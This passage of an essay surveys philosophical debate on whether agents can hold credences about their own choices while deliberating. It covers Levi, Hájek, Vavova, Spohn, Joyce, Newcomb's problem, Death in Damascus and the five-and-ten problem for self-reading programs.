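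The efficacy condition assures Ruth only that she will cycle *if* she chooses to cycle and bet, not that she will choose this. The price of 10 shows which combination is best for her, not how likely she is to cycle. Levi accepts much of this. He says that a betting rate she has while choosing "does not reveal a degree of belief", and that his argument always depended on the assumption that credences and betting rates coincide.

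A calculation that is not in Levi's reply makes that supposition harder to defend. Suppose Ruth sells the bet instead of buying it, so she receives the price and must pay 10 if she cycles. She can then take the bus, worth 6, and keep the money, which is better than cycling without a bet, worth 7, at any price above 1. She would therefore buy the bet for as much as 10 and sell it for as little as 1. For a bet on the weather with a credence of 0.7, both limits would be 7. At 5.50 she would as readily buy as sell, but this price reflects only her slight preference for the bicycle, and its ratio to the prize would change if the prize were larger. The calculation is consistent with Spohn's claim that such bets measure no credence, but it contradicts Levi's claim that the rate is 1.

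Levi also clarifies that he does not think act credences are incoherent. Ruth could have them while deliberating, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". She cannot use them to calculate expected values without making the principles of choice empty. This claim is much weaker than his slogan suggests. It is also close to Spohn's argument that act credences serve no purpose, and so it raises Rabinowicz's question of why a person should get rid of them.

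### Hájek's case for act credences

Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things under one's own control. Hájek replies that he does not find it absurd. He thinks a person usually has better evidence about her coming choice than other people do, because she knows what they know and can also notice which way she is leaning.

Two of Hájek's objections to Levi are especially strong. First, a rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about herself is rarely that good. Levi would say that her bets commit her to this certainty, but that is true only if betting rates are credences. Second, even someone who is certain that she will choose rationally may have to deliberate to find out which choice is rational. Until Ruth has compared 7 with 6, both the bicycle and the bus remain serious possibilities for her. If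 she could see the answer at once, Hájek says, she would not need to deliberate, and the slogan should be that rationality crowds out deliberation.

He also describes what obeying the strong thesis would be like. Suppose you know a great deal about someone's options, preferences and habits, and have estimated how likely she is to make each choice. You then discover that she is you. If you are deliberating about that choice, the thesis requires you to give up your estimates, although you have only learned more. When you finish deliberating, you may have credences about the choice again. On the standard view, people should revise their credences only in response to evidence, and starting to deliberate is not evidence against anything.

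In another of his cases, you are choosing between jobs at two universities when one of them raises its offer by $10,000. You have not decided, but you would naturally think that you are now more likely to accept that job. A defender of the strong thesis could say that you think this only when you stop choosing and observe yourself. Hájek discusses a similar proposal by the philosopher Huw Price, that people keep their act credences while deliberating but disconnect them from the decision. Hájek points out that disconnecting them does not stop them from being credences.

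### A harder choice

In *Deliberation and prediction*, her 2016 reply to Hájek, Vavova grants that he has undermined many of the arguments for the strong thesis, but she thinks he misses what makes the thesis attractive because his examples, such as ordering wine, are too easy. Following the philosopher Berislav Marušić, she considers someone who is thinking about running a marathon and has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If this person believes she will stick to the training, she goes against her evidence, but if she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it.

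Vavova compares her with a runner who always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But nobody can decide to win a lottery, whereas the first runner can decide not to give up. If she treats her perseverance like a lottery draw, she is mistaken about what is up to her and may bring about the failure she predicts. She should not ignore the odds either. A smoker who ignores them, for example, may try to quit without support at a stressful time. Vavova therefore rejects the claim that deliberation removes act credences and proposes that it "complicates" them.

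She sketches two ways this might work. The runner might be more confident of success than her record suggests, because the outcome is up to her, or she might keep the estimate of 30% but trust it less. The first is doubtful, since keeping her earlier resolutions was up to her too, and the record already reflects that. The second is easier to accept, because a new training plan could make her old failures a poor guide to her chances now.

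Neither suggestion supports the strong thesis. Finishing the marathon is not yet one of the runner's options under the efficacy condition. She can choose now to sign up or to start training, but she will have to choose many more times to keep training. Levi lets people assign probabilities to such later choices. Vavova's example is about how to use a discouraging prediction when making a resolution, which is a problem even for someone who accepts Hájek's arguments.

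In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that much of the remaining disagreement is about words. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey defined credences by the choices people make between bets. In his model, we infer a person's credences from her choices, so the model has no place for her uncertainty about a choice she is now making. The strong thesis is true within this model. But Liu and Price show that the model is easy to extend, for example by giving the person a digital assistant that estimates how likely she is to perform each act and adding its estimates to her own.

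Ramsey's definition is useful for building a decision model, and Spohn's principle is a reasonable rule for what to put into one. But "credence" can also mean how strongly a person expects something. In that sense, neither Spohn nor Levi gives Ruth a reason to abandon her 70% while she is deciding, provided she does not count it in favour of the bicycle.

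## Newcomb's problem and agents that predict themselves

In Newcomb's problem, a person's choice is evidence about something she cannot affect. Suppose Ruth faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is right 99% of the time, whichever act people choose.

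Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how good an outcome one should expect on learning that one will perform it. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so on this theory Ruth should take one box.

Causal decision theory also lets an outcome's probability depend on the act, but it takes this dependence to be causal and not merely evidential, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Ruth's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so if q is her credence that it holds the million, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q to her and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000.

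Her act credence does affect q. If she has a credence of p that she will take one box, then q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p.

| Credence that she will take one box | Credence that the million is there | Causal value of one box | Causal value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 | 696,000 | 697,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |

How much Ruth expects to win depends heavily on what she predicts she will do, but whatever she predicts, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more than taking one. She can therefore rank her options without assigning probabilities to her own acts, so a causal decision theorist can accept the strong thesis in this case.

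### When the ranking depends on the prediction

This is not true of Gibbard and Harper's problem Death in Damascus. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city he will choose, again with 99% accuracy, and will wait for him there. Whichever city the man thinks he is more likely to choose, the other looks better to him. Suppose survival is worth 100 to him and death 0. If his credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.3, he thinks it 30.4% likely that Death will be there, so Aleppo is worth 69.6 to him and Damascus 30.4. If his credence is 0.7, the values are reversed, and at 0.5 they are equal.

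Under the strong thesis, he has no act credence. He then has no definite credence about where Death will be either, since that would fix his act credence, and so the causal values are undefined. Hájek makes the general point that causal decision theory seems to need act credences whenever a person's acts are correlated with the facts that determine what those acts would cause. This counts against Spohn's claim that act credences play no part in choosing.

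The same difficulty arises in a less symmetrical example, where a defender of the strong thesis can't reply, as they might about the two cities, that nothing favours either option. The example is Andy Egan's, and the philosopher James Joyce (2009) examines it in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. You can shoot a king whose death would benefit everyone. Killing him is worth 10, missing −10 and holding fire 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but certain to miss. You think it 30% likely that you have it. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. At first, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it looks better than holding fire. But noticing that you prefer to shoot is evidence that you will, which is evidence that you have the lesion and would miss.

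Egan concluded that causal decision theory wrongly recommends shooting. Joyce replies that the theory only evaluates shooting at each moment, and that you should not act on the evaluation until it reflects everything you know about what your acts would cause, including which way you are leaning. Your opinions settle when you think it 50% likely that you have the lesion, and shooting and holding fire are then equally good. Your act credence in shooting at that point is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 if you hold fixed how likely you think the lesion makes each act, or 0.6 if you hold fixed how likely you think each act makes it that you have the lesion. Joyce prefers the first approach but admits he has no principled argument against the second. On either approach, act credences help determine when you are ready to choose.

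### Evidential theory without act credences

The strong thesis seems to threaten evidential decision theory more directly. The usual definition of P(B given A) is P(A and B) / P(A). If Ruth has no credence that she will take one box, then she has no probability that the million is there given that she does, and she could not calculate the 990,000.

Rabinowicz replies that Ruth can have the conditional probability anyway. Her credences may contain gaps, as long as someone could in principle fill them in consistently. Hájek rejects the strong thesis, but he has an independent reason to treat conditional probabilities as basic, because the probability of any event given itself should be 1 even if the event has no unconditional probability. Ramsey also thought that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. Ruth can therefore keep both evidential values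 without having a credence about which act she will choose.

The reply works only if she does not know too much about the predictor. So far, "99% right" has meant that he correctly predicted 99% of the people who took one box and 99% of those who took both. Suppose Ruth also accepts that 99% of his one-box predictions and 99% of his two-box predictions are right. Two equations now connect p, her credence that she will take one box, with q, her credence that he predicted it:

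- q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p
- p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q

Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = 0.0198 + 0.9604p, so p = 0.0198/0.0396 = 0.5. Ruth now has a credence about her own act, derived from facts about the predictor alone.

This could easily happen in practice. Ruth might have a record of 1,000 earlier players, of whom 700 took one box and 300 took both. The predictor was right about 693 of the one-boxers and 297 of the two-boxers, which is 99% of each group. He made 696 one-box predictions, of which 99.6% were right, and 304 two-box predictions, of which 97.7% were right. If Ruth applies all these percentages to herself, she must think it 70% likely that she will take one box. To obey the strong thesis, she has to accept the success rates for each act and reject those for each prediction, although they all come from the same record. This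 is consistent, but she needs a reason for it other than wanting to avoid an act credence.

Levi describes the predictor's reliability as the probability that a person takes one box given that the predictor said they would. To calculate the evidential values from this, Ruth also needs probabilities for the predictions, and together these give her credences for her own acts. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem and so can't bring causal decision theory into conflict with its rivals. This conclusion depends on how one states the problem. If Ruth learns only how probable a correct prediction is given each act, she has the conditional probabilities she needs. Levi accepts theories that rank options by the probabilities of consequences given each option, and on such a theory she should take one box.

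### Hearing the prediction

The weak thesis alone causes far less trouble. Ruth can face a 99% accurate predictor and have any credence between zero and one that she will take one box. Even an infallible predictor is compatible with the thesis as long as she does not know what he predicted. She can be certain that his prediction matches her choice without being certain of either. Taking one box then has an evidential value of 1,000,000 and taking both has an evidential value of 1,000, but on the causal rule taking both is still worth 1,000 more.

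Suppose the infallible predictor tells Ruth that he predicted one box. If she has no doubt about him, she is certain that she will take one box, and on Levi's version of the weak thesis, taking both is no longer an option. Yet she believes that taking both would get her $1,001,000. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* presents a similar dilemma about Bob, a rebel, in which either the prediction is wrong or he does not rebel. If Ruth would always take the extra thousand, an infallible predictor cannot tell her that he predicted one box. He can tell her that he predicted both, in which case the opaque box is empty, she takes both for $1,000, and he is right.

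*Decision and foreknowledge* reports that David Lewis thought choices made with foreknowledge were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". But when Ruth hears the prediction that she will take both boxes, it agrees with her reasons. Pamela Hieronymi's 2026 draft *Prediction and Decision* defends the view that a person can be certain of a decision and still have to make it. She distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that no decision can affect. If you have an unalterable 30% chance of developing an illness, you are uncertain about the outcome but have nothing to decide. If you are certain that you will accept a job, you may still have to decide to, because whether you accept depends on your decision.

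Hieronymi describes a case in which your certainty about what you will do comes from someone else. A friend who knows you well says that you will adopt a child, and you believe her. You do not yet see the reasons for adopting as clearly as she expects you to, so you still have to work through the decision, and you can do that without forgetting or doubting what she said. Hieronymi uses the case to answer an opponent who could say that you are certain only because you have already decided.

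This example counts heavily against the strong thesis and versions of the weak thesis that rule out belief. It is less conclusive against Levi, because trusting a friend does not usually mean treating her as infallible. Ruth's case removes that doubt because she is certain that she will take both boxes. She still takes them for the extra thousand, and she would leave the transparent box if she decided to. It is more natural to call this a choice than to say that the announcement left her with nothing to choose. Levi can avoid that conclusion only by insisting that an option must be something she has not ruled out, which is the point in dispute.

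If she hears "one box" instead, she has good reason to take both but is certain that she won't. Hieronymi calls such cases unhappy. A more ordinary example is Professor Procrastinate, who ought to write a review and knows he won't. Hieronymi attributes the trouble to the conflict between what he expects to do and what he thinks he should do, not to his certainty.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

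Joyce goes further and argues that choosing requires beliefs about one's own decision. Liu and Price quote at length from his *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), where he distinguishes deciding to do something from doing it. Under the efficacy condition, an agent who has a credence about the decision also has one about the act.

Joyce thinks an agent's beliefs about what she will decide are self-fulfilling. While the bicycle and the bus seem equally good, Ruth is equally confident of deciding on each. As she works out that the bicycle is better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and this growing confidence is evidence that she will. When she becomes certain, she has made up her mind. Her belief would be wishful thinking if it did not help to make itself true. Joyce agrees with Spohn and Levi that she must never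 reason that she should cycle *because* she is likely to. Like Levi, he calls act credences epiphenomena, but he keeps them because they are tied to the beliefs that cause her to act.

This view also supports his position on Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey came to argue that people facing it know so much about the correlation between their acts and the predictions that they cannot see themselves as choosing freely, and so are not really making decisions. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that a person who is choosing can create evidence about her act that outweighs any earlier correlation. He concludes that Newcomb's problem is a real decision and a counterexample to evidential decision theory.

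Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Ramsey and Levi hold that an intention is not a belief. On their view, Ruth first forms the intention to cycle and then believes that she will. Joyce counts the intention itself as partly a belief. But both sides agree that Ruth does not decide by predicting her act from her past behaviour, and Joyce says that she need not fit her beliefs about her act to earlier evidence.

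Self-fulfilment does not fully explain why she may ignore that evidence. Liu and Price imagine a coin with a sentence on each face to the effect that the coin has landed with that face up. Whichever sentence lands face up will be true, but we can still estimate the chances before the toss. Liu and Price take their own explanation from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do, you normally answer by considering what to do.

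This reconciles Joyce and Levi fairly well, because it explains how a person learns what she will do by deciding. But it does not show that Ruth loses her 70% credence while she is deciding. As Hájek points out, people can have credences without attending to them. Ruth may be thinking about the rain and the bus timetable while still remembering how often she cycles.

### Spohn's case for one box

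Spohn was a committed two-boxer for decades, but in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. Two-boxers usually explain their poor winnings by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, a reply he now finds self-pitying.

Spohn begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will read your intention, and you keep the money even if you don't drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you cannot intend to. Spohn replies that if you have really decided before midnight, you will not reconsider. Your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the money is worth the illness.

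He treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If Ruth's decision came before the prediction and influenced it, deciding on one box would help bring about the million. Under the causal rule, with the same 99% accuracy, that decision is now worth 990,000 and deciding on both is worth 11,000. The decision causes both the prediction and the later act, so nothing in the present changes the past.

Ellery Eells had proposed a different causal story, in which some earlier factor influences both the prediction and Ruth's decision. Once she knows her own beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. Taking both boxes is then worth 1,000 more than taking one, even on the evidential rule. So the right choice may depend on whether the predictor responds to her decision or to the earlier factor that influences it.

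Spohn keeps his principle that decision models should not contain act probabilities, but only for the basic model in which a person compares her options. He adds a larger model that includes her decisions as causes, and in that model she has probabilities for her acts. She is also certain which decision situation she is in. If that situation determines her act, she must be certain of the act too, which the weak thesis allows only if she has already decided. The principle now restricts only what goes into one kind of model, so it is easier to defend than the claim that people have no credences about their own acts.

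Spohn's argument is weakest when Ruth first hears about the boxes as she stands in front of them. He suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered it. In that case she discovers her decision instead of making it, which is close to predicting herself. If she had no such commitment, Spohn's argument gives her no reason to leave the thousand.

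### Programs that reason about their own output

In a passage quoted by Liu and Price, Ramsey distinguishes a degree of belief in q given p from a degree of belief in "not-p or q". A program that treats the two as the same can make a bad choice. In the five-and-ten problem, a program must take either $5 or $10 and gets whatever it takes. It can read its own code and, in this idealised version, can check whether any sentence has a proof. Let S be the sentence "If the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0." The program first checks whether S has a proof and, if it does, takes the option that yields more according to S.

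1. If S has a proof, the program takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In standard logic, "if p then q" means "not-p or q", which is true whenever p is false. The second half of S is therefore true as well.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the program can prove this from its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S. The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

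Withholding act credences would not prevent this, because the program never uses any. It goes wrong by relying on "if it takes $10, it gets $0", which is true only because it does not take the $10. A program that used probabilities would face a related problem if it were certain of taking the $5, because the usual formula for the value of taking $10 would then divide by zero. The weak thesis would rule out that certainty. Treating conditional probabilities as basic would also help, since the program could then be sure of getting $10 given that it takes $10, whatever it expects to do. To repair the proof-based program, its designers would need conditionals that, like these probabilities, do not depend on which option it takes.
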